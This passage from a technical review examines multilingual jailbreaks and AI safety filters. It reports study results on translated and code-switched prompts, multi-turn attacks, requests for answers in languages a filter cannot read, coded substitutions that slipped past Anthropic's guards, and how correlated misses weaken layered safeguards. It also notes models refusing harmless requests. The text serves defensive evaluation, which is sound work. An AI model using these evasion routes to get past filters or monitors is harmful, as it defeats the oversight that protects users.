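MultiJail, another test collection from 2023, became the standard for later work. Deng and colleagues built it from 315 English prompts, which they had manually translated into nine languages. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) reports that they found attacks succeeded more often outside English, and more often still in languages with fewer resources. Yoo and colleagues then had GPT-4o merge the ten versions of each prompt into a single text, averaging about eight languages, and tested these texts on ten models available in mid-2024. These are the rates for GPT-4o itself.

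| | English | One low-resource language | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 14% | 21% | 26% |
| Answers with a refusal phrase | 99% | 67% | 54% |
| Relevant answers | 89% | 59% | 67% |

Refusals were 45 percentage points lower for the mixed text than for English, but harmful answers were only 12 points higher. Much of the difference must be answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, including some that missed the point of the request. Reporting only the drop in refusals would make the mixed text look almost four times as effective as it was. In English, the harmful answers and those with a refusal phrase add up to more than 100%, because an answer can open with an apology and still be harmful.

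Two other models in the test suggest that understanding mixed prompts is dangerous only when a model is bad at refusing harmful requests. Qwen 1.5, with 7 billion parameters, gave relevant answers to 85% of the mixed prompts and harmful answers to 47%, both the highest shares among the models compared. Claude 3 Sonnet gave relevant answers to 80% and harmful ones to 3%, though it may have had an unfair advantage, because most of the MultiJail prompts came from a dataset that Anthropic had published and may have trained it on. In this test, larger versions of the open models tended both to understand the mixed prompts better and to answer them less harmfully.

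GPT-4o wrote the mixed prompts and graded the answers, including its own. Like the merged prompts used to test guards, the mixed prompts poorly represent everyday code-switching.

### Models that are least safe in English

By 2026, the simple rule that models are less safe in lower-resource languages no longer held for many commercial models. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the MultiJail prompts. Most were the smaller and faster versions from 2024 and 2025. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which gave the 61 configurations mentioned earlier. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of ten languages, and another model, GPT-5.2, graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

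Over all ten languages, the share of unsafe answers ran from 2.3% to 28.1%, depending on the configuration.

| Family | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% |

The 22 configurations that did worst in English included all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older studies. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so these are fewer than 22 separate observations. With one configuration per model, six of 16 models did worst in English, about the same proportion.

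Zhang and colleagues took their way of splitting up these rates from educational testing, where statisticians separate the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. Their formula for the chance of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first bracket describes the model. θ is its general robustness, and δ is an adjustment for how much better or worse it does in this particular language. The second bracket describes what it faces. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds for all models and requests, and τ is what remains, the extra difficulty of this request in this language. α measures how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

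For a model with θ = 1 and a request with β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(1), or 73%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to 62%, and if the request also has τ = 2 in that language, it falls further to 18%. A developer would want to address the first drop with broader safety training in the language, and the second by looking closely at that one request.

Closer inspection sometimes reveals a mistake in the test. The prompt with the largest τ in seven of the nine non-English languages asked how to hot-wire a car, but one of the translations asked how to warm up a car, which a model has no reason to refuse. Native speakers judged 11% of the prompts they checked in Chinese, Thai and Bengali to have noticeable translation problems or worse. Overall, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts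 as mostly or entirely harmless in their wording, so some responses counted as failures in these studies may be reasonable help.

A model could give few harmful answers outside English because it fails to understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok, the only model family where they saw signs of it. They had a second model read Grok's answers in English and three lower-resource languages and mark those that showed it had not understood the language of the prompt. The second model marked about 2% of the answers in the three other languages and 0.6% of those in English, where the marks were presumably errors. Without the marked answers, Grok's unsafe rate was 22% in English and between 13% and 16% in the others, so its refusals outside English were mostly real refusals rather than failures to understand.

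Nobody has explained why some models are less safe in English. The prompts, which people wrote in English, may become less effective when translated. Zhang and colleagues think this explanation unlikely, partly because English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on a second collection, XSafety. But that collection relied on machine translation, so it doesn't fully rule this out. The differences between model families suggest that developers' choices in safety training also matter.

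In the same data, models were more often inconsistent in low-resource languages, refusing a prompt on some of the ten tries and answering it on others. If a service relies on the model to refuse, an attacker using one of these languages may get an answer by repeating the prompt, without switching to another language. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

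### Translation alone and translation in conversation

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, compared two ways of attacking seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They used English and four African languages (Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu). The first attack was a single translated request from MultiJail. Only one model exceeded a harmful response rate of 10%, in two of the languages, and its highest rate was 17%. They concluded that translation alone no longer works well.

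That seems to describe the rates correctly, but their evidence that language makes no difference is weaker. They kept only translations that scored well on automatic quality checks, which left 47 prompts. English had the lowest harmful rate for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few prompts, the test could easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points.

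The second attack spread the harmful aim over several messages, none of which had to look very alarming. Success rates were far higher, and they were high in English too.

| Language | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 84% |
| Afrikaans | 60% | 78% |
| Swahili | 42% | 71% |

The 55 conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded in English against some model, so these rates are higher than untested conversations would have produced, but the comparison between languages is still informative. Switching to another language added little to an attack that already worked in English. The attacks worked less often in Xhosa and Zulu, and the models gave more garbled or irrelevant answers in those languages, so poor understanding again protected them to some extent.

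Native speakers then corrected the machine-translated first message and adapted the rest of the conversation to the model's replies. The average success rate rose from 60% to 76%. Better translation, which Marx and Dunaiski credit for the increase, can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. That is more than it rose in Xhosa or Zulu. In any language, a person who reacts to the model's answers is more effective than a fixed script.

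### How far the newest models back up the filter

The newest commercial models refuse nearly all single harmful requests in widely used languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). Without the extra safeguards used in production, the model gave no harmful help in 94.7% of its answers. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own chat site, the share was 99.5%. A developer who builds on the model without such instructions could therefore see about ten times as many harmful answers as Anthropic does on its own site. The model refused none of the harmless requests without the instructions and 0.3% with them.

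Those percentages pool all seven languages, which can hide a weak result in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts, 96% in six of them and 87% in the seventh would also average 94.7%. Some indirect evidence suggests that no language is lagging in this way. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. Anthropic also attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against its predecessor Opus 5 to one subject, illegal drugs. But none of the seven is a low-resource language, so the results don't cover the languages in which filters tend to be weakest.

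The evidence on low-resource languages comes mainly from open models, and the results vary widely. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports average attack success rates in these languages ranging from 1% to 37% across seven models. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. Harmful answers probably rose by less, since a response that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. In the tests for *How I Aligned Your Model*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gave almost no harmful answers, but it also refused many harmless requests in every language. Behind a weak input filter, it would protect speakers of low-resource languages partly by refusing to help them, even with some harmless requests.

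A good current model can make up for most of what an input filter misses when someone sends a single request in a major language. In a low-resource language, one model may do this and another may not, and only a test in that language will show which. Long conversations remain a problem even for the newest models. On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single requests without the chat site's instructions, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at resisting attackers who adapt over several messages. Still, a service most needs a working filter alongside the model during long conversations, and a filter that can't read the user's language is of little use there.

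## Answers written in a language the output filter cannot read

The output filter is the last component that can stop a model's answer to a harmful request from reaching the user. It has to judge the answer in whatever language the model used, which may differ from the language of the request. A user can write in English and ask for a reply in Catalan, as translators and language learners often do. A test that uses one language for the whole conversation therefore misses most combinations of request and reply languages.

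### The grid of request and answer languages

The tutor's model handles English, Portuguese, Spanish and Catalan. The grid shows which guard could work for each pair of request and answer languages if the tutor had one guard for requests and another that saw only the answers, and both covered only English and Portuguese.

| Request | English answer | Portuguese answer | Spanish answer | Catalan answer |
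|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Both | Both | Input only | Input only |
| Portuguese | Both | Both | Input only | Input only |
| Spanish | Output only | Output only | Neither | Neither |
| Catalan | Output only | Output only | Neither | Neither |

A developer who tests one language at a time tries only four of the 16 pairs, and in all four either both guards work or neither does. The test includes none of the eight pairs in which one guard has to catch the harm alone.

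With n languages, there are n² possible pairs of prompt and answer languages, and the two languages match in only n of them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes PolyGuardPrompts, a common test set for guards, as 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. That covers 17 of 289 pairs and leaves 94% untested. Operators can reduce the number of pairs by restricting the languages in which the model may answer, but many don't want to.

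### Which language the model answers in

Models sometimes reply in a different language from the request, even when nobody tells them to. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a page that directly helped with the harmful aim. They separately varied the languages of the request, the page and the required answer.

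When requests were translated into Igbo and Swahili, four commercial models answered in English about 22% of the time, while four small open models did so 71% of the time. For Chinese and Hindi requests, the shares were 6% and 55%, respectively. An output filter that covered only English could therefore read most of the small models' answers to the Igbo and Swahili requests, but only about a fifth of the commercial models' answers. As models get better at replying in the user's language, such a filter can read fewer of their answers.

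Nawal and colleagues then kept the requests in English and translated only the pages. The models still mostly answered in English, and the share of harmful answers did not consistently rise. But when the instructions required an answer in the page's language, the commercial models' share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. Both figures are high partly because the model had just read a page full of harmful help. With that instruction, 97% of the answers were in languages other than English, so an English output filter could have read almost none of them, even though an English input filter could have read every request.

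The increase was 12.3 percentage points for Chinese and Hindi. For Igbo and Swahili it was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, because a large fall in Swahili for one model offset increases in the other three. About half of the newly harmful answers replaced refusals, so changing the answer's language weakened the effect of the model's safety training as well as putting the text in a language the filter cannot read. How well the grader reads Chinese or Hindi doesn't seem to explain the result, since grading English translations of the answers gave a similar rise, to 56.3%.

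Requiring the small models to answer in Igbo or Swahili cut the share of harmful answers by 13 percentage points. An automated audit of their harmless answers in these languages found that only 18% were real refusals. Most of the others either gave the language as the reason for not complying or contained nothing usable. Much of the apparent safety again seems to come from the models' poor command of the language.

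### Harmful answers in 19 languages

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of output filters in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*. They tried to stop models from helping with a single forbidden task, making a bomb, hoping this would be easier than solving safety in general. They had GPT-4o write harmful answers in 19 languages other than English and gave these to several classifiers. The four built on weaker models all missed the harmful answers, while the one that used GPT-4o caught them. Wang and colleagues took this as a reason to match the classifier's abilities to those of the model it checks.

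The failures are weaker evidence about the effect of language than they appear, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the same four classifiers had already failed on this content in English. They rated each classifier by the share of ordinary requests it would have to refuse to catch every successful attack, and counted anything above 5% as a failure. In English, the four weaker classifiers scored 6%, 18%, 22% and 96%, while the one built on GPT-4o scored 0.2%. Translation may have made the classifier at 6% noticeably worse, since it had only just failed in English, but Wang and colleagues don't give the scores for translated answers needed to check this.

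The GPT-4o classifier recognised this harm in the other languages as well as in English. Most of those were widely spoken languages of Europe and Asia, so the result may not extend to languages that GPT-4o handled badly. Matching abilities also did not make the classifier safe in general. When answers contained text written to mislead the classifier about what it was judging, it would have had to refuse every ordinary request to catch them all.

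The people who check filters cannot read every language either. Wang and colleagues relied on human judges and allowed them to use the model under test to help read conversations in unfamiliar languages. The researchers acknowledge that this can fail if an attack has also made the model unreliable as a translator or adviser.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of guards, on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They varied these examples by paraphrasing, translating, adding known jailbreak techniques and combining such changes. The output guard rescores the answer after each token, without access to the request.

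In training, each complete answer has a label y, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The guard learns to predict that label from every partial version of the answer. If s₁, s₂, …, sₜ are its scores between 0 and 1 after each of the first t tokens, training pushes

pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

towards y. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. At first every token's own score counts, which keeps the learning stable. Later the highest score so far counts, which fits the way the service uses the guard, since it can't resume an answer it has cut off. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the service would stop at the third token.

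A guard that sees only the answer can miss harm that depends on the request. A user might set up a code in which ordinary words stand for dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input guard to block requests that set up coded communication or would make the answer unintelligible on its own. That training doesn't cover a plain request to reply in an unfamiliar language such as Lao. The answer would be intelligible on its own to anyone who reads Lao, so the output guard has to be able to read it too.

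Adding the two guards cut the success rate of jailbreaks on questions related to chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. It also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and, as mentioned earlier, increased computation by 23.7%. The jailbreak success rates average over many ways of disguising a request, so they don't show how well the guards worked in any particular language. The test probably contained few plain translations, because it used only techniques absent from the guards' training examples, and those examples included translation. The results may therefore reveal little about how well the guards handle translation.

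Tests of an earlier prototype give some idea of what the output guard adds. On a sample of attempts by people paid to break the system, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with an input guard and 0.5% with both guards. However, this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The tests also exposed a simple fault in the surrounding software, which at first let through up to 128 more tokens after the output guard flagged an answer.

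When a guard checks an answer token by token, how quickly it recognises harm matters as well as its final verdict, and that speed could easily differ between languages. Lenin and colleagues built such a guard for 17 languages. It stops an answer when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. Three tokens may be three words in English but only part of one word in a script that the tokeniser splits into fragments. Their benchmark counts a harmful answer as caught if the guard flags it at any point. A guard that took two paragraphs to recognise harm in Tamil but two sentences in English would get the same score in both, though the Tamil reader would have seen far more of the harmful answer.

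### Reading the request together with the answer

Later testing showed that attackers could still get coded answers past Anthropic's two guards. In some cases, attackers had the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, or hide the instructions in riddles that made sense only alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two guards with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens together with the request. They needed no new training method, because the existing type of input guard worked well in this role.

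People paid to attack the two systems found 13 serious weaknesses in the older one over 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. A weakness counted as serious if it gave detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The rate fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries, but the exchange classifier used about 50% more computation. The counts are too small to be conclusive. If the two systems had been equally robust, chance alone would have produced a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier roughly a quarter of the time. There is still good reason to expect an improvement, because the exchange classifier has all the information that the old output guard had and more.

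Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the computation to about 3.5% of the older system's by adding a first check that reads the protected model's internal activity. Only the 5.5% of traffic that this check flags goes to a separate guard. The combined system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. Such a check can draw on the model's own understanding of a language, but that may not be enough to close the coverage gap. Balani and Panda's classifiers also relied on a model's internal activity, and they did much worse in Swahili and Amharic than in English. Like the 2025 results, Cunningham and colleagues' results are not broken down by language.

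Reading both the request and the answer can increase or reduce the number of language pairs a guard covers. In the tutor's grid, a guard that had to understand both texts would work for only four of the 16 pairs. One that could reach the right verdict from either text would work for 12, but it would have to determine when it could rely on the text it understood. A harmful request, for example, doesn't prove that the answer is harmful, because the model may have refused.

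Guards can easily learn to ignore this distinction. Lenin and colleagues first trained an English output guard on 478,532 answers in the usual way. Almost 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from their first token, so the guard could do well by relying mostly on the request. They then tested it on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. It labelled both answers correctly in 13.9% of the pairs, whereas random labels would have got 25% right.

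They corrected this with about 106,000 more examples, in which each safe answer was paired with an unsafe answer to the same request in similar words. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly and turned harmful later. Averaging the original guard with a version trained on these examples raised the average F1 on six English tests from 73 to 84 and cut false positives by 38%.

The experiment was in English, but a guard that mainly judges the request could do more damage when the request and answer are in different languages. It could pass a harmful answer in plain English because the request was in Swahili, or block a good refusal in Swahili because the request was in English and sounded dangerous. Tests that use the same language for both would not reveal either mistake as a problem of mixed languages.

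### Are answers harder to judge than requests?

Outside English, guards seem to judge answers less well than requests, based on published scores. *SingGuard* compares many guards on PolyGuardPrompts, both on the requests alone and on the answers together with the requests. The false positive rates in the table below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Guard | Request F1 | Request recall | Request false positives | Answer F1 | Answer recall | Answer false positives |
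|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard, 8 billion | 88 | 89% | 10% | 83 | 88% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict setting | 88 | 87% | 9% | 80 | 85% | 6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 88 | 83% | 5% | 78 | 70% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72 | 58% | 2% | 72 | 57% | under 1% |
| WildGuard | 77 | 64% | 2% | 50 | 65% | 20% |

F1 is lower on answers than on requests for four of the five guards, but for SingGuard and Qwen3Guard this is mostly because the test had a smaller share of harmful answers. The published figures imply that about 43% of the requests were harmful but only 18% of the answers. When harmful items are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a guard flags, so its precision and F1 fall even if its error rates stay the same. If 43% of the answers had been harmful and the error rates had not changed, SingGuard's F1 on answers would have been about 90, slightly above its score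 on requests, and Qwen3Guard's would have been 88, the same as on requests.

The other two declines are harder to dismiss. GuardReasoner-VL missed many more harmful answers than harmful requests, and WildGuard wrongly flagged harmless answers at about ten times the rate of harmless requests. But WildGuard's result may partly reflect how the SingGuard team ran it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a report on another guard system, gives WildGuard a score of 64 instead of 50 on the PolyGuardPrompts answers.

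Guards score much higher on the answers in RTP-LX, the second test set in *SingGuard*, but these scores are nearly worthless as a measure of accuracy because about 95% of the answers are harmful. A guard that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 97.3, the same as the top-scoring guard, Granite Guardian. Granite Guardian had a recall of 99.99%, and the published figures imply that it also flagged practically all the harmless answers. SingGuard flagged about four-fifths of them.

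Per-language scores are more useful for finding a coverage gap. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on a guard that explains its verdicts, lists F1 by language for the PolyGuardPrompts requests, and *OpenGuardrails* does the same for the answers. Each conversation appears in every language, so a different share of harmful items can't explain a lower F1 in Arabic than in English.

| Guard | Requests, English | Requests, Arabic | Answers, English | Answers, Arabic |
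|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89 | 53 | 75 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77 | 64 | 70 | 63 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion, strict setting | 89 | 86 | 79 | 79 |

WildGuard scored about 40% lower in Arabic than in English on both requests and answers. Llama Guard 4 lost proportionally more on answers, and Qwen3Guard lost little on either. A service that uses WildGuard to check both requests and answers would therefore have much the same gap in both checks. Using a different guard for the answers would help only if it could read the languages the first one couldn't.

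An output filter does have one advantage over an input filter, since the answer may be plainer than the request. *CultureGuard* includes a multilingual test with jailbreak prompts, in which the aim is often hidden. An earlier guard in Nvidia's Nemotron family had an F1 of 67 on the prompts and 87 on the answers. Llama Guard 3 scored 72 and 78, and Llama Guard 4 scored 70 on both. As with PolyGuardPrompts, the share of harmful items may differ between prompts and answers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But dangerous instructions are plausibly easier for a guard to recognise than a deliberately disguised request, provided it can read the language.

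## How misses in several layers combine

A second filter is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, 1% get past both. But two filters that handle the same languages badly tend to miss the same requests, so the share that gets past both can be several times higher.

### Multiplying miss rates

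Engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. It is attractive because no single protection has to be nearly perfect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful requests that two filters miss. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one filter makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, both filters miss a share p₁p₂. In general the share that both miss is

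J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two filters' misses on the same requests, with each miss scored as 1 and each catch as 0. The formula is exact, and Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that simple multiplication is the special case where ρ is zero. For two filters that each miss 10%, J is 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1, in which case the second filter catches nothing that the first one misses. A negative ρ is better than independence because each filter tends to catch what the other misses.

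*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards missed the same harmful actions. It tested 560 actions of the kind an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were chat models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. Only 1.1% would have got past both if their misses had been independent, so the result implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. The pattern set missed 13.4% of the actions. The pattern set and one of these judges both missed 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

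Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar on general test questions: when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they were accurate overall. Buying guards from two companies therefore doesn't make their misses independent.

Combining patterns with a chat model looks more promising, but probably less so outside English. A list of English patterns matches nothing in a Khmer request, so p₁ is 1 and J equals the judge's miss rate. Yang did not compare languages, and nobody in the test was trying to evade the safeguards. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the pattern set's misses also overlapped noticeably with the judges' misses.

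### Language as a shared cause

Language alone can make two filters' misses correlated, even if the filters share no code or training data. In this invented example, two filters have the same miss rates, and their misses are independent within each language.

| | English | Language X | All harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Missed by each filter | 5% | 80% | 8.75% |
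| Missed by both filters | 0.25% | 64% | 3.4% |

Each filter misses 8.75% of harmful requests. If the misses were independent, both filters would miss 0.77% of requests, but the actual figure is more than four times as high, and ρ is about 0.33. The misses are correlated because a request that one filter misses is more likely to be in X. Only 5% of all harmful requests are in X, but 46% of those that the first filter misses are. The second filter misses 39% of the requests that the first has missed, compared with 8.75% overall.

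Researchers who studied software reliability worked out this effect in the 1980s. Some critical systems run two programs that separate teams have written for the same task, in the hope that they won't fail together. In their review of this work, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which the two programs fail independently on any given input, but some inputs are harder than others. If θ is the chance that a program fails on an input, the chance that both fail on a random input is

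E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so the two programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts. In the example above, the average squared is 0.77% and the variance between languages adds 2.67 percentage points, which gives the 3.4%.

That 3.4% is for a typical mix of requests. Someone who always writes in X gets past both filters 64% of the time. If the model complies with 40% of the requests that reach it in X, the attack success rate is 0.64 × 0.40 = 25.6%. In English, the rate can't exceed 0.25%, even if the model complies with every request that reaches it.

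Multiplying by 40% is valid here because 40% is the model's rate on requests that have already passed the filters. The imaginary tutor's 4% attack success rate also came from applying each layer's rate only to what the previous layer had let through. A guard's published miss rate usually can't replace such a figure, because its developers measured it on a general test set, not on what gets past the other layers.

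A low correlation in a single-language test doesn't show that two filters are safe together, either. If every request in the example were in X, the filters would miss independently (ρ would be zero), but 64% of requests would still get past both.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same reasoning to systems that detect computer intrusions. They recommended measuring each detector separately for every type of attack, because attackers control how common each type is. With languages as the types, the share of requests that both filters miss is

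J = Σ wᵢ(aᵢbᵢ + cᵢ),

where wᵢ is the share of harmful requests in language i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two filters' miss rates in that language, and cᵢ is the covariance of their misses within it, which captures any remaining tendency to miss the same requests.

Two filters with different weak languages do much better together than two with the same one. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are in English, 5% in X and 5% in Y. One filter misses 80% of requests in X, the other misses 80% in Y, and both miss 5% of everything else. Each misses 8.75% on average, but together they miss only 0.63%, slightly less than the 0.77% predicted by multiplying their average miss rates. Someone who always writes in X gets past both filters 4% of the time, compared with 64% if both were weak in X. Each filter's average miss rate is the same in either case, so the averages don't reveal this difference.

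Both examples assume cᵢ is zero, which is optimistic, since a subtle request is probably hard for any filter to recognise in any language. In the worst case, the filter with the lower miss rate in each language catches everything the other catches there. The pair with the same weak language would then miss 8.75%, no better than one filter alone, while the pair with different weak languages would miss 5%.

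### Do real filters have the same weak languages?

Sabadin and colleagues did not report how often two systems missed the same statement in their hate-speech detection tests, so the table below gives a rough estimate. It combines the systems' separate miss rates, weighting the eleven languages equally and assuming that misses are independent within each language.

| Pair | Product of the average miss rates | Estimated joint misses |
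|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) and PolyGuard | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) and the toxicity classifier | 8.7% | 8.2% |

Both guards are weakest in romanised Hindi and Arabic, so language more than doubles the number of statements that both miss. They would both miss about 0.06% of hateful statements in English and 31% in romanised Hindi. The true figures are probably higher, because some statements within each language are likely to be difficult for both guards.

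The toxicity classifier and Qwen3Guard are weak in different languages. The classifier missed 19% of hate in romanised Hindi, compared with 54% in French, so pairing the two produces no extra joint misses due to language. But the classifier isn't a good second layer, because it also flagged 58% of the harmless statements in romanised Hindi. A filter that flags more than half of everything will catch much of what another filter misses.

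Other evidence suggests that guards tend to struggle with the same languages. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), Turkish was harder than German or French for every guard tested. The base model's refusals may follow a different pattern. English had the highest rate of unsafe answers of the ten languages when Zhang and colleagues pooled their 61 model configurations. A model that is less safe in English than in other languages could make up for filters that are weak outside English, but the models that did worst in Swahili or Javanese could not be relied on to do so.

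### Seven safeguards, attacked separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how well estimates for individual safeguards predict what happens when someone attacks the whole system. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training, with seven safeguards:

- two checks on statistical features of the prompt
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two detectors that read the model's internal activity
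- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a procedure that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote

They used 100 harmful requests, and their main attacks were automated searches that repeatedly revised a prompt to get a harmful answer past the defence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that are easy to confuse.

| What the tester does | What it measures |
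|---|---|
| Attacks each safeguard separately | Whether the same harmful aims can get past each one, in whatever wording works |
| Gives every safeguard the same prompt | Whether they miss the same inputs, which is what ρ in the formula describes |
| Attacks the assembled system | How often an attacker gets a harmful answer |

When one of the invented filters is weak in X and the other in Y, a tester who attacks each separately in its weak language gets past it 80% of the time. But a single message in X gets past both only 4% of the time. A report that gave only each filter's worst result would make this pair look as bad as two filters that are both weak in X.

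When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards separately, the correlations between pairs that did not include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. As a control, they ran the same attack three times on the model with no added safeguards, and the requests that succeeded in each run had an average correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.026, which is less than the variation between the control runs, so the correlations are not clear evidence of a serious weakness shared by the safeguards.

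Most of the overlap arose because the model answered some requests more readily than others, so the correlations didn't show that any two safeguards shared a particular weakness. Controlling for this cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. A multilingual study would need a similar control, since two safeguards might miss the same Swahili prompts because those prompts are subtle in every language.

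The safeguards were also tested on the same 800 prompts, and the results for two safeguards had a correlation of 1. This was because neither had blocked anything, so the model's answers were the same behind both. Two English word lists would look just as closely matched on requests in Khmer, because neither would block any of them.

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first type of attack, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%. None of the other six safeguards brought it below 65%. A second type of attack got past the guard 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. It succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguards, so the guard seems to have made little difference to it. Even a very low success rate may therefore depend more on the attack than on the guard.

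To see whether they could predict the strength of the whole system, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the requests that had succeeded against every safeguard in the separate attacks. For the six safeguards without the guard model, this gave an estimate of 47.3%. When they attacked the six together, 57.3% succeeded. (Multiplying the six separate success rates would give about 14%, but each rate already reflects the model's own refusals, so that would count those refusals six times.)

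The best of the six allowed 64.7% of attacks on its own. Adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, compared with an estimated 17. On Llama 2, an older model that refuses more readily, the estimated success rate was 1.3% and the actual rate was 6.3%. With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded on either model to tell whether the estimates were too low.

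Alotaibi and Ahmed did not vary the language of the requests, so applying their result to language switching is an inference. The inference is reasonable because an attacker facing the whole system can look for a language that every layer handles badly, much as Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for wording that worked against every layer. But their experiment does not show how large the error would be for languages, and both models are small and old.

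### What a correlated layer can still add

One might conclude that correlated layers are useless, but Alotaibi and Ahmed explain why that doesn't follow. Adding a second filter reduces the share of harmful requests that get through by

p₁ × (1 − m),

where m is the chance that the second filter misses a request that the first one has missed. This is greater than zero whenever the second filter stops anything that the first admits. In the invented example with one weak language, the second filter cuts the misses from 8.75% to 3.4% despite the correlation. Most of that benefit goes to English, where it stops 95% of what the first filter lets through. In X it stops only 20%.

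Software experiments also found a benefit from combining programs despite correlated failures. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, but systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a particular combination will work.

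A filter's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it will add to other layers. In Yang's tests, extra rules for cloud services cut the pattern set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that got past any group of three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, yet it caught two or three of the actions that got past each group, if an action referred to a human counts as a miss.

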